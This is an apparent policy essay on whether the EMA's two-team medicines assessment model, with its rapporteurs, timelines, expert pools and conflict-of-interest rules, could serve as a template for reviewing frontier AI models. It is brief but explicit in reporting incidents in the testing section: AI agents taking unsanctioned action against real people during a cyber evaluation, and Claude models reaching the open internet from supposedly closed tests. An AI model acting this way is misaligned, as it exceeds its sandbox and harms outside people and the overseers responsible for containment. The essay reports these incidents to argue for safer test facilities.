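If major objections remain, the company may give the committee an oral explanation, at its own request or the CHMP's. The committee can also put specific questions to outside specialists, including doctors and patients, often about how the medicine would work in everyday practice. The committee must adopt its opinion by day 210. Members usually reach a consensus. If they cannot, the majority decides, and the EMA publishes the dissenting views with the dissenters' names.

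A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. The CHMP appoints a new rapporteur and, if necessary, a new co-rapporteur, who consider only the points the company raises and only the data available the first time. They have 60 days, with no clock stop. The company can ask the committee to consult a group of outside experts. It cannot submit a new trial, so it cannot use the appeal to complete an incomplete application.

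However, the re-examination is less independent than a court appeal, because the same committee adopts the final opinion, though with new rapporteurs. The PRAC rapporteur also normally stays on, unless the refusal concerned risk management.

### Opinions in 2025 and agreement with the FDA

In 2025 the CHMP adopted 104 positive opinions (about 78%) and 7 negative ones (5%), and companies withdrew 22 applications (17%), according to EMA's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026). Negative opinions and withdrawals together made up 22% of these 133 cases, close to the 25% that the EMA had given the Ombudsman some years earlier.

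The low refusal rate makes the committee look more lenient than it is. A company can withdraw its application after reading a list of major objections, before the committee refuses the medicine, and some of the 22 withdrawals presumably happened for this reason. The positive opinions also included 41 biosimilars and 10 generics, whose active substances regulators already know well. None of the seven refused products appears to have been a biosimilar or generic, so the committee refused 7 of the other 60 products on which it gave an opinion, or about 12%. The refused products included treatments for Alzheimer's disease, Huntington's disease and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which patients have few alternatives, so the committee evidently refuses medicines even when the need is great.

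We can't tell from these figures whether the CHMP was right. Comparing its decisions with the FDA's on the same drugs gives a rough check, because the FDA uses its own staff and procedure. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that the two agencies largely agreed, especially since 2009. But European approval came a median of about 12 months later, and the time from application to a positive decision was more than twice as long. Clock stops probably account for part of the difference.

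A second comparison, *FDA first to global follow-on*, looked at the reasoning behind approvals in 28 cases where the EMA approved a cancer drug after the FDA had approved it through an expedited route. In 19 cases, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. The comparison included only drugs that the EMA eventually approved, so it cannot show how often the EMA refused drugs the FDA had approved.

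For breast cancer drugs, then, Europe waited longer than the United States and mostly reached the same decisions. This weakens the case for copying the European procedure for AI models, which change faster than medicines. The agreement does not prove that the second report is useless, because the FDA also reviews applications thoroughly, and two careful reviews of a good trial should agree. The second report should be worth more when the evidence is harder to interpret, as it more often is with AI.

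### What the two teams would do with a frontier model

For a frontier model, the developer would notify the review body some months before it expected to finish, and the body would invite bids. Both teams would receive the same file, containing technical documentation, a summary of the training data, the developer's test results with complete run records, a description of the safeguards and a plan for monitoring the model after release. They would also need access to the version of the model intended for release and to one with reduced safeguards, of the kind developers already supply to CAISI.

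The teams would have to do more experimental work than their counterparts in medicine, who could not repeat a trial with thousands of patients. An AI team can repeat many of the developer's tests within days and design its own. Each team would probably need groups to study cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and behaviour the developer did not intend. A smaller group, with the PRAC's role, would study the monitoring plan and how well the developer protects the model's weights from theft.

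The two teams should not share their methods until both have reported. If they give the same model different tools and instructions, and one gets it to break into a test network while the other does not, the committee learns how much the result depends on the tester. A single team would have reported only one of these results, possibly with high confidence.

At the peer review, members would look for weaknesses in both sets of tests and agree on questions for the developer. Getting past the safeguards against weapons advice would be a major objection, while a gap in the documentation would usually be a lesser concern. In the first clock stop, a drug company answers mainly with explanations, further analysis and changes to its risk management plan. An AI developer may prefer to train the model further until the problem disappears, which would give the committee a changed model to review. The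 teams would have to repeat at least the tests that the new training could have affected, including some that the model had passed.

A re-examination would need a similar adjustment. "The same data" could mean the records of the first tests and a preserved copy of the model. New rapporteurs could then rerun a disputed test on that copy, which medicines assessors cannot do with a finished trial. But the developer should not be able to submit an improved version at this stage, for the same reason that a drug company cannot submit a new trial.

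Confidentiality might be the hardest part to arrange. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

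A second reader matters more for this kind of evidence than for most. At the EMA, every CHMP and PRAC member receives both teams' reports, so a specialist who was on neither team can object to a conclusion. An AI committee could do the same only if all its members worked under strict secrecy rules and the developer had no power to edit what they saw. The EMA's handling of suppliers' secrets is a partial precedent. If a supplier keeps its manufacturing process for an ingredient confidential, the assessors send the supplier their criticisms in an appendix that the company applying for authorisation does not receive. The results of military or intelligence tests could similarly go in a classified appendix, although only members with security clearance could then check them.

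### One rapporteur and two contributors

The EU's Scientific Panel on AI also uses rapporteurs, but its resemblance to the CHMP is limited. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task, after consulting the panel's chair. It must do so when the panel helps a national market surveillance authority. When the AI Office decides to act on an alert, the panel's secretariat must appoint three members to advise on the measures. Members can express interest in a task, much as CHMP members bid for an application, and the Commission considers their expertise, their availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns.

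A rapporteur and two contributors working together can correct each other's mistakes, but the rules do not require them to write separate reports. If the rapporteur persuades the contributors early, the rest of the panel may never learn that another reading of the evidence was possible. The CHMP's rapporteurs also have teams to support them, whereas panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities. Three professors with other jobs could write a useful opinion on a test method, but they could hardly carry out a full assessment of a frontier model.

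The wider panel is also less able to check the work. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see a developer's documents, so most members voting on an alert based on those documents would have to rely on the three's account of them.

The pay rules may also discourage independent work. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office has requested, but members who begin preparing an alert on their own initiative are not entitled to pay.

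The rules do cover one conflict between roles. When the Commission wants a panel member to help evaluate a model on its behalf, it must consider whether this would affect the member's impartiality in any panel task already under way. If so, it must give that task to someone else. This resembles the EMA's separation of advice from assessment, but it applies only to current tasks. A member who had helped the AI Office develop a test the year before could still lead the evaluation that used it.

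The Commission could make the panel work more like the EMA without new AI legislation by appointing two rapporteurs for separate tasks on the same AI model and asking each for an opinion. The rapporteurs would still lack staff, and the AI Office would have to find the funding.

### How often experts agree

Two reports are worth commissioning only if competent experts sometimes disagree. Experts in AI safety do, even on carefully chosen questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.

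From the results, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had expressed strong confidence, and labelled the better proposal in each. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts would presumably agree less often on an ordinary sample, because Baig and colleagues had selected these pairs for high agreement.

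A second assessor could help a committee spot errors. Suppose two researchers each match the label with a probability of 0.77, and their errors are independent. Both match it in about 59% of cases (0.77 × 0.77), and both miss it in about 5% (0.23 × 0.23). In the remaining 35% or so they disagree, and the committee would know to look more closely. With one assessor, the committee would receive a judgement at odds with the label 23% of the time, without any warning.

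In practice the gain would be smaller, because experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. The labels are also researchers' judgements, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is also a different task from choosing between two research proposals. It might be easier when a test has a clear result and harder when it does not. Still, the figures support the EMA's practice of having the two teams write their reports before they discuss the application. If they discussed it first, they would probably agree more often, but the committee would lose the warning that their disagreement gives.

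AI models cannot yet take over this part of the work. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. In another trial, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they received to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026). Assessment teams could use AI to run thousands of tests quickly, but for now they would need people to decide which tests to run and what the results mean.

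### How far AI advances during an assessment

A year-long assessment is slow by the standards of AI. METR tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America, the time horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the four-month doubling continues, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of *t*/4 in *t* months, or eightfold in a year. The table applies this formula to the periods in the EMA's procedure and to the access window in the US executive order.

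| Period | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Government access under Executive Order 14409 | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Accelerated EMA assessment, without clock stops | 150 days | 2.3 times |
| Standard assessment under the new EU law, without clock stops | 180 days | 2.8 times |
| Standard assessment in 2026, without clock stops | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| Standard assessment in 2026, with clock stops | About 12 months | 8 times |
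| From letter of intent to opinion | About 19 months | 27 times |

The model under assessment stays much the same during this time, unless the developer retrains it. The growth is how far the newest models would have moved ahead by the time the committee gave its opinion. A developer that began the European procedure with a letter of intent might not yet have started to train the model it described. When it received permission to sell that model 19 months later, the model would be far behind the developer's latest work.

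The trend may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Newsroom America likewise notes that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. But slower growth would still be a problem for a slow review. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would still nearly triple in a year.

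The effects of the assessment also depend on where it applies. If only the EU required it, European users would have older models than people elsewhere, including people who might attack European networks. If every major market required it, users everywhere would be about a year behind the developers, who could go on using their newest models internally because a licence to release a model does not by itself control internal use.

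### The objection that delay costs more than it saves

Opponents of licensing argue that the benefits people lose while waiting for approval outweigh the harm that review prevents. The Out of Control article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses beta blockers as its main example. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

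Out of Control also argues that regulators are biased towards caution. The public blames them when a drug they approved turns out to be harmful, but rarely notices the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good one. The paper says AI would make this problem worse, because a general-purpose model can speed up work in many fields at once, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws, and delaying it would hold up all of them. Large firms could wait, but start-ups and university laboratories often could not.

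The article compares the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. This is partly unfair to regulators, because most of those years go to laboratory work and clinical trials, and the EMA's review takes only about a year. Even so, a year is roughly the whole useful life of a frontier model by the article's own estimate. The beta blocker case, in which Europe was faster than the US, is also weak evidence in the EMA's favour, given the agency's later record on breast cancer drugs.

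Suppose a model would bring benefits worth *B* a month and a review takes *T* months. If the review has a probability *p* of preventing a harm of size *H*, it is worth the delay roughly when *p* × *H* is greater than *B* × *T*. Opponents of review tend to think that *B* is very large and *p* is small, since nobody knows how to prove a model safe. Supporters point to *H*, which could be a pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system. Neither side can measure these quantities well. But a one-month review needs to prevent only a twelfth as much expected harm as a twelve-month one to be worth the delay, so much of the argument depends on how fast a committee can work without missing the dangers it is looking for.

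Accelerated assessment is one of several ways the EMA can work faster. The two teams report by day 60 instead of day 80, and the committee finishes within 150 days. This is a modest gain for AI, since 150 days is still a third to a half of a model's useful life by the article's estimate. Only 3 of the 104 positive opinions on medicines in 2025 followed an accelerated assessment. The EMA normally moves a few products ahead of the rest, which would not help much if nearly every frontier model qualified as urgent.

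A rolling review, like the phased review in the new EU law, would save more time by starting on each part of the evidence as it becomes ready. For a frontier model, the teams could start with the developer's plans for training data and security, then review its safeguards, and spend the final months on the model itself. They could not finish before training ends, however, because the last stage may bring out abilities that a nearly complete model lacks.

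Assessing a model while it is still being trained would save the most time. The precedent is PRIME, the EMA's scheme for promising medicines that address an unmet medical need. Janiak explains that the committee starts appointing a rapporteur as soon as it accepts early evidence that the medicine could work, whatever the planned date of application. The rapporteur may therefore have followed the medicine for years by the time the company applies. According to the EMA, sixteen medicines entered the scheme in 2025, and six that had gone through it received positive opinions.

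The EU could appoint an AI rapporteur equally early, because providers already have to notify the Commission of the most advanced models during development. The rapporteur's team could test intermediate versions and prepare its methods, and would then only need to confirm its findings on the finished model. A rapporteur appointed early gets to know the developer well and may grow attached to the project, a risk that worried the Ombudsman. PRIME limits this risk by appointing the co-rapporteur only after the letter of intent, so that the second team assesses the product without having been involved earlier.

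With both teams ready in advance, the final stage might fit into the 30 days that the US order allows. Shrinking the EMA's timetable in proportion, with no clock stops, would make the two reports due on day 11, the questions on day 17 and the outstanding issues on day 26. A committee that met monthly, as the CHMP does, could not keep to this timetable, and a developer with a serious problem to fix would need more time. Thirty days could be enough for a model in which the teams found nothing alarming, but the committee would need to be able to stop the clock if they found a serious problem.

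## National agencies and the shared pool of experts

Two teams can assess a frontier model within weeks only if they are trained and available before the developer applies. The EMA has such teams for medicines because national agencies employ assessors all year round and lend them for European work. A government that copied the CHMP without this arrangement would lack the assessors who write the reports the committee discusses.

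### How the EMA borrows its experts

Each EU member state appoints one CHMP member and an alternate after consulting the EMA's management board, according to EMA's *CHMP members*. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are outside the EU but apply much of its law as members of the European Economic Area (EEA), do the same. The committee can also co-opt up to five experts in fields where it needs more knowledge. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) list the five then serving. Two specialised in biological medicines and advanced therapies, and the others covered trial statistics, the quality of non-biological medicines, and the study of medicines' effects in large populations.

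Under EU law, committee members must rely on the scientific work and resources of the national agencies. Each agency must monitor the scientific level and independence of the evaluation. Member states must not give members instructions that conflict with their tasks. A government that told its member to support a domestic company's drug would presumably break this rule. The rule is needed because many members and assessors owe their jobs to the governments that might want to influence them.

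Agencies also contribute when they are not leading an assessment. *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects*, a study of the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board, describes both roles. When the Netherlands supplies a rapporteur, the board prepares the assessment report. When two other countries lead, the board still evaluates the drug and the rapporteurs' reports before the CHMP meets. A CHMP member can therefore bring colleagues' criticisms of a report to the meeting, even in a field the member knows little about.

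The EMA had 5,276 medicines experts on its register at the end of 2025, almost 18% of whom (934) had registered that year, according to the EMA's *Annual Report on Independence* (2026). Many experts also work for universities or hospitals, so the pool extends well beyond the national agencies. But registration only makes someone eligible for the EMA's work, which includes working parties and advisory groups as well as assessments, so the number of people who could start on a new application next month must be far smaller.

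### How countries share the work and the fees

Rapporteurs can recruit assessors from any EEA country, and the EMA strongly encourages these multinational teams to increase capacity. A small agency with one excellent statistician can contribute to an assessment that it could not lead. The EMA has arrangements for dividing the fee among the participating agencies, so the smaller agency also gets paid. In the scheme's first four years, almost all eligible countries took part to some degree, according to Citeline's *EMA's Multinational Approach Brings All But Two Member States Into New Drug*. But only about 10% of the initial applications submitted in 2015 involved such teams.

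The work has not always been evenly spread. Citeline's *EMA Redistributes Responsibility For 370 Drugs Currently Overseen By UK* reported that, because of Brexit, the EMA had to find new rapporteurs or co-rapporteurs for more than 370 medicines. A notice on the plan, *Brexit*, explains that for most products the existing co-rapporteur would take over as rapporteur, up to ten products per national agency. The EMA would give generics to the agencies of newer member states, which had done little of this work and wanted more. The network could cope with losing such a busy member partly because a second agency already knew each of the more complex products.

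Companies pay for most of this work. The EMA's 2025 budget was about €600 million, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), with 91.4% of its income coming from evaluating medicines and other services and 8.3% from the EU budget. New fee rules took full effect in January 2025, and the management board called them important for keeping the network sustainable. The fees give national agencies income from European work, which can help pay for permanent assessors.

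The signs of a shortage of assessors are mostly indirect. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* describes the aim of the two-year pilot that gives some biosimilars a single rapporteur as the best use of the expertise available in the network. EMA would have less reason to try this if it had assessors to spare. The membership lists also suggest that small countries have few people to send. One person held Malta's seats on the CHMP, the PRAC and the advanced therapies committee, and was also an alternate on the management board. On the orphan medicines committee, 5 of the 30 national seats were empty. All 30 on the CHMP were filled, though, so countries seem to fill the most important committee first. Small agencies will have fewer seats to fill once the orphan and advanced therapies committees are abolished.

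### Whether Europe has AI assessors to lend

National medicines agencies supply expertise to the EMA. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities instead ask the Scientific Panel for help. The European Commission presents this arrangement as a way to strengthen national capacity. Legislators evidently did not expect every country to have its own specialists in advanced models.

Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported in May that several European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests. France set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in 2025. At EU level, the cybersecurity agency ENISA began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had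 released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not test.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the European body best equipped to assess frontier AI models, but it is outside the EU. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more overall capacity than CAISI. An EU review body could ask the institute for help, but could not assign it assessments the way the EMA assigns them to member states' agencies.

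Many of the other people with the right skills work at universities, think tanks and independent testing organisations. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, argues that the Scientific Panel needs evaluators who, working outside the leading companies, have uncovered the abilities and risks of general-purpose models. He also wants members in their 20s and 30s who do technical work, and thinks that earlier EU expert groups, made up of AI generalists, had mixed results. Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament and took part in the negotiations on the AI Act, but was writing in a personal capacity.

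Zenner's emphasis on young specialists points to a difference between assessing AI models and assessing medicines. A clinical assessor's experience stays useful for decades because the basic design of a controlled trial changes slowly, but someone who last tested a frontier model two years ago may not know how to get the best performance out of a current one. National AI agencies would therefore have to let their assessors spend much of their time on research, or replace them often.

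Money would probably be a smaller obstacle than recruitment. Suppose developers release 24 frontier models a year, based on the six in three months cited by critics of the US executive order. If each model needs two teams of 15 people for two months, the work comes to 1,440 person-months a year, or 120 full-time assessors. At €150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost €18 million a year, or €750,000 per model. The leading developers could easily pay that as a fee. But the review body would have only a handful of developers to charge, far fewer than the EMA has, so a single company might provide a quarter of its income.

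### Computing power and access to the model

An AI team that runs its own tests needs computing power as well as the developer's file, because it may have to run the model thousands of times. In April 2026 the UK institute tested the Mythos preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. According to The Next Web, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and was the first to complete it.

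A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts can do the task, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. To estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points either way, a team would need about 320 attempts (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05²). Even with only ten attempts at each combination, a team testing 100 tasks with three sets of tools and instructions, on versions of the model with and without safeguards, would make 6,000 runs. Two independent teams would make 12,000.

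Testers can save some of this effort. The UK institute, UK AISI, has published a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Ten attempts at a task may be enough if they all fail or all succeed. The saved computing power can go to tasks with mixed results.

The hardware a team needs also depends on how it accesses the model. If it uses an API, the developer's machines do most of the computing, which is convenient for a small agency, but the developer may be able to see the tests and could train a later model on them. If the team receives the weights, it can keep its tests secret and examine the model's internal workings, but it needs enough specialised chips to run the model and enough security to prevent theft of the weights. Few national agencies could meet both conditions alone, so a shared European facility would make more sense than 30 separate ones.

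Teams also need a secure place to run the tests. UK AISI has reported that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Anthropic separately reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were meant to be closed. An inexperienced AI team could cause harm during the assessment itself, whereas an inexperienced medicines assessor may miss a problem in the data but does not endanger anyone by reading it. A review body should therefore check a national agency's test facilities before it lets the agency bid for work.

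### National quotas on the Scientific Panel

The Commission selects individual experts for the Scientific Panel from those who apply, and the EU has not tried to build a network of AI agencies for it. Every EU and EEA country should have at least one national on the panel and no more than three. The minimum applies only if suitable people apply and the panel can still cover all the expertise it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of these 30 countries.

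On a full panel of 60, one seat per country takes up half the places, and no country can hold more than 5% of the seats. The four-fifths rule reserves at least 48 seats for nationals of the 30 countries. That leaves at most 12 for everyone else, including experts from the UK and the US, where much of the work on testing frontier models is done. Swiss experts also have to compete for these 12 because Switzerland is not in the EEA, although Zenner counts it among the countries with reserved seats. The quotas are less restrictive than they look because they are based on nationality, not place of work. A Portuguese researcher at a London testing organisation would count as Portuguese.

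Member states had to approve the rules, and Zenner says they used this power to press for the quotas. He doubts that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus can each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission at least to use the exception to the one-per-country rule, and ideally to ignore nationality and choose the best of the hundreds of applicants.

The CHMP produces competent opinions under an even stricter national quota, but this does not prove him wrong, because a CHMP member from a small country can rely on the assessment teams' reports and the advice of colleagues at home when voting. Panel members have no such teams, so giving a seat to a weaker candidate because of nationality reduces the panel's capacity. The quotas would do less damage if each rapporteur had a staff. The Commission already keeps a reserve list of suitable applicants who did not get a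 seat, to replace members who leave early, and it could also recruit assistants from that list.

A decision to withdraw a model would affect users and companies across the EU, which is a good reason to give every country a voice. Governments are also more likely to support such a decision if their own nationals helped examine the evidence. The EMA gives each country a vote on the opinion but assigns the assessment to the best team. An AI review body could do the same.

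The panel's pay and terms of office also make it hard to build lasting expertise. The Commission pays members by the task and reimburses their travel, but their employers receive nothing comparable to the fees paid to national medicines agencies, so a university that releases a professor for two months gets little in return. Members serve for two years at a time, and when one leaves, much of what that person learned about a developer's models may be lost, whereas a national agency that loses an assessor keeps the files and the rest of the team.

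### The US request to withhold models from British testers

The US government has shown how much the testing of American models abroad depends on its consent. Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

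The White House made no public statement at the time. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) noted that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. The account of the request therefore comes largely from unnamed officials.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of US organisations on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times reported that no major model had bypassed the institute in this way before. The model has relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, so outside testers had particular reason to want access. The relationship had been much closer a year earlier. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages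 of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, but did not explain why it had excluded the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Given this, the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 could have been an isolated case, but Politico's report then suggested a wider policy.

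On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described the reversal as a softer US stance on international safety work. But the administration could change its mind again. In June it had imposed export restrictions that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted those on Fable 5 in July. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that officials were dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

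Observers disagreed about what the UK should learn from the Mythos 5.1 episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy could rely on the institute for at most another two years. Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relied on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing.

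The EMA gets its evidence from mandatory testing, whether or not the FDA has finished its own review. The European network has worked well enough even when it approved drugs later than the FDA, as with breast cancer drugs. An AI network could also accept American agencies testing American models first, if it knew it would get to test them before they went on sale in Europe.

However, when a model has cyber capabilities, receiving it after the US does creates a risk that medicines regulators do not face. The US wanted time to secure its own systems before others received the models. If it finds and repairs weaknesses during that time, European hospitals and power companies that use the same software may remain exposed until their governments learn what to fix. Sharing the test results quickly would reduce this risk, even if the model arrived later.

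A legal requirement to test before sale would also not affect a developer that kept its model out of Europe. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considers a model that nobody in the EU can use but that someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems, and finds it unclear whether the AI Act would apply. Drug regulators rarely need to worry about a medicine sold only in another country, but AI regulators do need to worry about models like this one. To review such a model, a European committee would depend on the goodwill of the developer and its government.

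Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because no government can control who tests them once they are public. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that they trailed those of the leading American models. European agencies could start with models like this, divide the tests among themselves and compare results without needing permission. They would gain experience of working as a network, though on models somewhat behind the frontier.

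## Conflict-of-interest rules for experts

Many potential recruits to an AI review body work for a developer, used to work for one, or depend on one for money or access to models. Medicines regulators face the same problem, because the doctors who best understand a new treatment have often helped a company test it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) manages such ties under Policy 0044, which it revised after two court judgments on the impartiality of its experts (EMA, 2024). The new version has applied since 1 May 2025.

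### Direct and indirect interests

EU law bars the EMA's committee members and experts from holding interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect their impartiality. The EMA's policy defines a competing interest as one that may affect an expert's impartiality in a particular EMA activity, or that people could reasonably think affects it. An expert can therefore have interests without having a competing interest. The EMA accepts that people gain expertise partly by working with companies.

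The policy divides interests into direct and indirect ones. Most direct interests are personal ties to a company, such as being employed by it or advising it (with or without pay), owning its shares, bonds or stock options, holding patents, or personally receiving fees or grants from it. A university researcher who helps develop a medicine under an agreement with a company also has a direct interest.

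Indirect interests include running a company-sponsored trial as an investigator, working at a university or hospital, and having a spouse, registered partner, parent or child with a direct interest in a company. A company grant to the expert's institution is also an indirect interest if it specifically supports the expert's work.

Experts need not declare money in a diversified fund if someone else manages it independently. They may also leave out reasonable travel and hotel costs that a company reimburses for a conference.

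### Restrictions by interest, date and role

What an expert may do depends on the kind of interest, whether it is current or past, and the expert's role. Annex 1 of the policy combines these factors in a grid. The table shows the grid's main rows for committee members and rapporteurs.

| Interest in a pharmaceutical company | Member with a current interest | Rapporteur with a current interest | First three years after the interest ends |
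|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | No EMA work | No EMA work | No part in work on the company's products |
| Shares and other financial interests | No EMA work | No EMA work | No restriction |
| Investigator in a company's trial | No part in work on that product or others for the same condition | Cannot lead on that product or others for the same condition | Members: no part in work on that product; rapporteurs: as for a current interest |
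| Grant to the expert's institution | No restriction | Cannot lead on the company's products | No restriction |
| Close relative's direct interest | No part in work on the company's products | Cannot lead on the company's products | No restriction |

An expert who sells their shares in a drug company can start work at once, but one who leaves a job there must stay away from the company's products for a three-year "cooling-off" period. The difference makes sense because a former shareholder no longer gains from the EMA's decision, whereas a former employee may still feel loyal to old colleagues or want to defend past work. The rule for chairs is stricter, and an expert who worked for a drug company in the previous three years cannot lead a committee at all.

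A professor whose department receives a grant from a company may discuss and vote on that company's medicine, but may not be its rapporteur, who leads the assessment. The EMA evidently considers the grant too weak a tie to justify excluding a committee member from the discussion or vote.

The policy also requires a member who intends to take a job with a company to tell the EMA immediately, even before signing a contract. The EMA then ends that member's involvement in all its work. One PRAC member and one working party member gave such notice in 2025.

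National agencies, however, handle the conflicts of interest of staff who work on EMA assessments at national level. Many of the people who write the rapporteurs' reports therefore come under their own agency's rules. The agencies revised their joint guide with the EMA's help to match the new policy.

### Expert witnesses

For some rare diseases, nearly everyone with specialist knowledge has worked with a company. The EMA may then invite one of them as an "expert witness". The witness gives written or oral testimony but does not join the committee's discussion or help reach its conclusions. A witness who testifies in person attends the meeting only while the company is present, and the company may question them.

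The committee hears what the expert witness knows, and the company can challenge it immediately. However, the witness cannot correct a misunderstanding that arises later, when the members deliberate alone.

### The university hospital case

In July 2018 the European Commission refused to authorise Aplidin, a treatment for a rare bone marrow cancer, after a negative CHMP opinion. Its maker, Pharma Mar, challenged the refusal in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Pharma Mar objected to two members of the scientific advisory group, a panel of outside specialists that the CHMP had consulted. Both worked at a university hospital that controlled a cell therapy centre, and the centre met the EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company. The court treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company and annulled the refusal in 2020.

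Germany and Estonia appealed to the Court of Justice in Joined Cases C-6/21 P and C-16/21 P. The Court ruled that the General Court was wrong to classify the hospital as a company solely because it controlled one (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment*, 2023). The judges feared that excluding all hospital staff would leave the EMA short of specialists, especially for rare diseases and advanced therapies.

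The Court of Justice of the European Union cited figures from the Estonian and German governments in its judgment. Tartu University Hospital, the only university hospital in Estonia, employed 4,656 people, of whom four made medicines. The Charité hospital in Berlin employed 20,900, with at most 100 in its commercial manufacturing units. People who work for or with such a unit still cannot advise the EMA, but their colleagues elsewhere in the hospital can.

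The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether one expert's work on rival medicines had created a conflict. In June 2024 the Commission revoked its refusal to authorise Aplidin, and Pharma Mar announced that the EMA would evaluate the drug again (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2024).

### The Hopveus case

The other judgment, in Case C-291/22 P, went against the EMA. D & A Pharma had applied to sell Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence, and asked for a re-examination after the CHMP gave a negative opinion. The CHMP consulted a specially convened group of experts. One expert was running the European trial of AD 04, another company's medicine for the same condition, and a second advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on particular products. The CHMP's second opinion was also negative, and the Commission refused authorisation in July 2020.

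D & A Pharma lost in the General Court, partly because it could not show that either expert had acted with bias. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products*, 2024). It ruled that the conflict of interest was a serious flaw in the procedure and that the CHMP should have consulted its standing psychiatry group.

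The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that an EU body must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, whatever its experts actually say or do. A company could hardly prove bias, because the experts' discussions are confidential. The expert group had adopted its opinion collectively, but this did not remove the doubt, since any member might have influenced the others.

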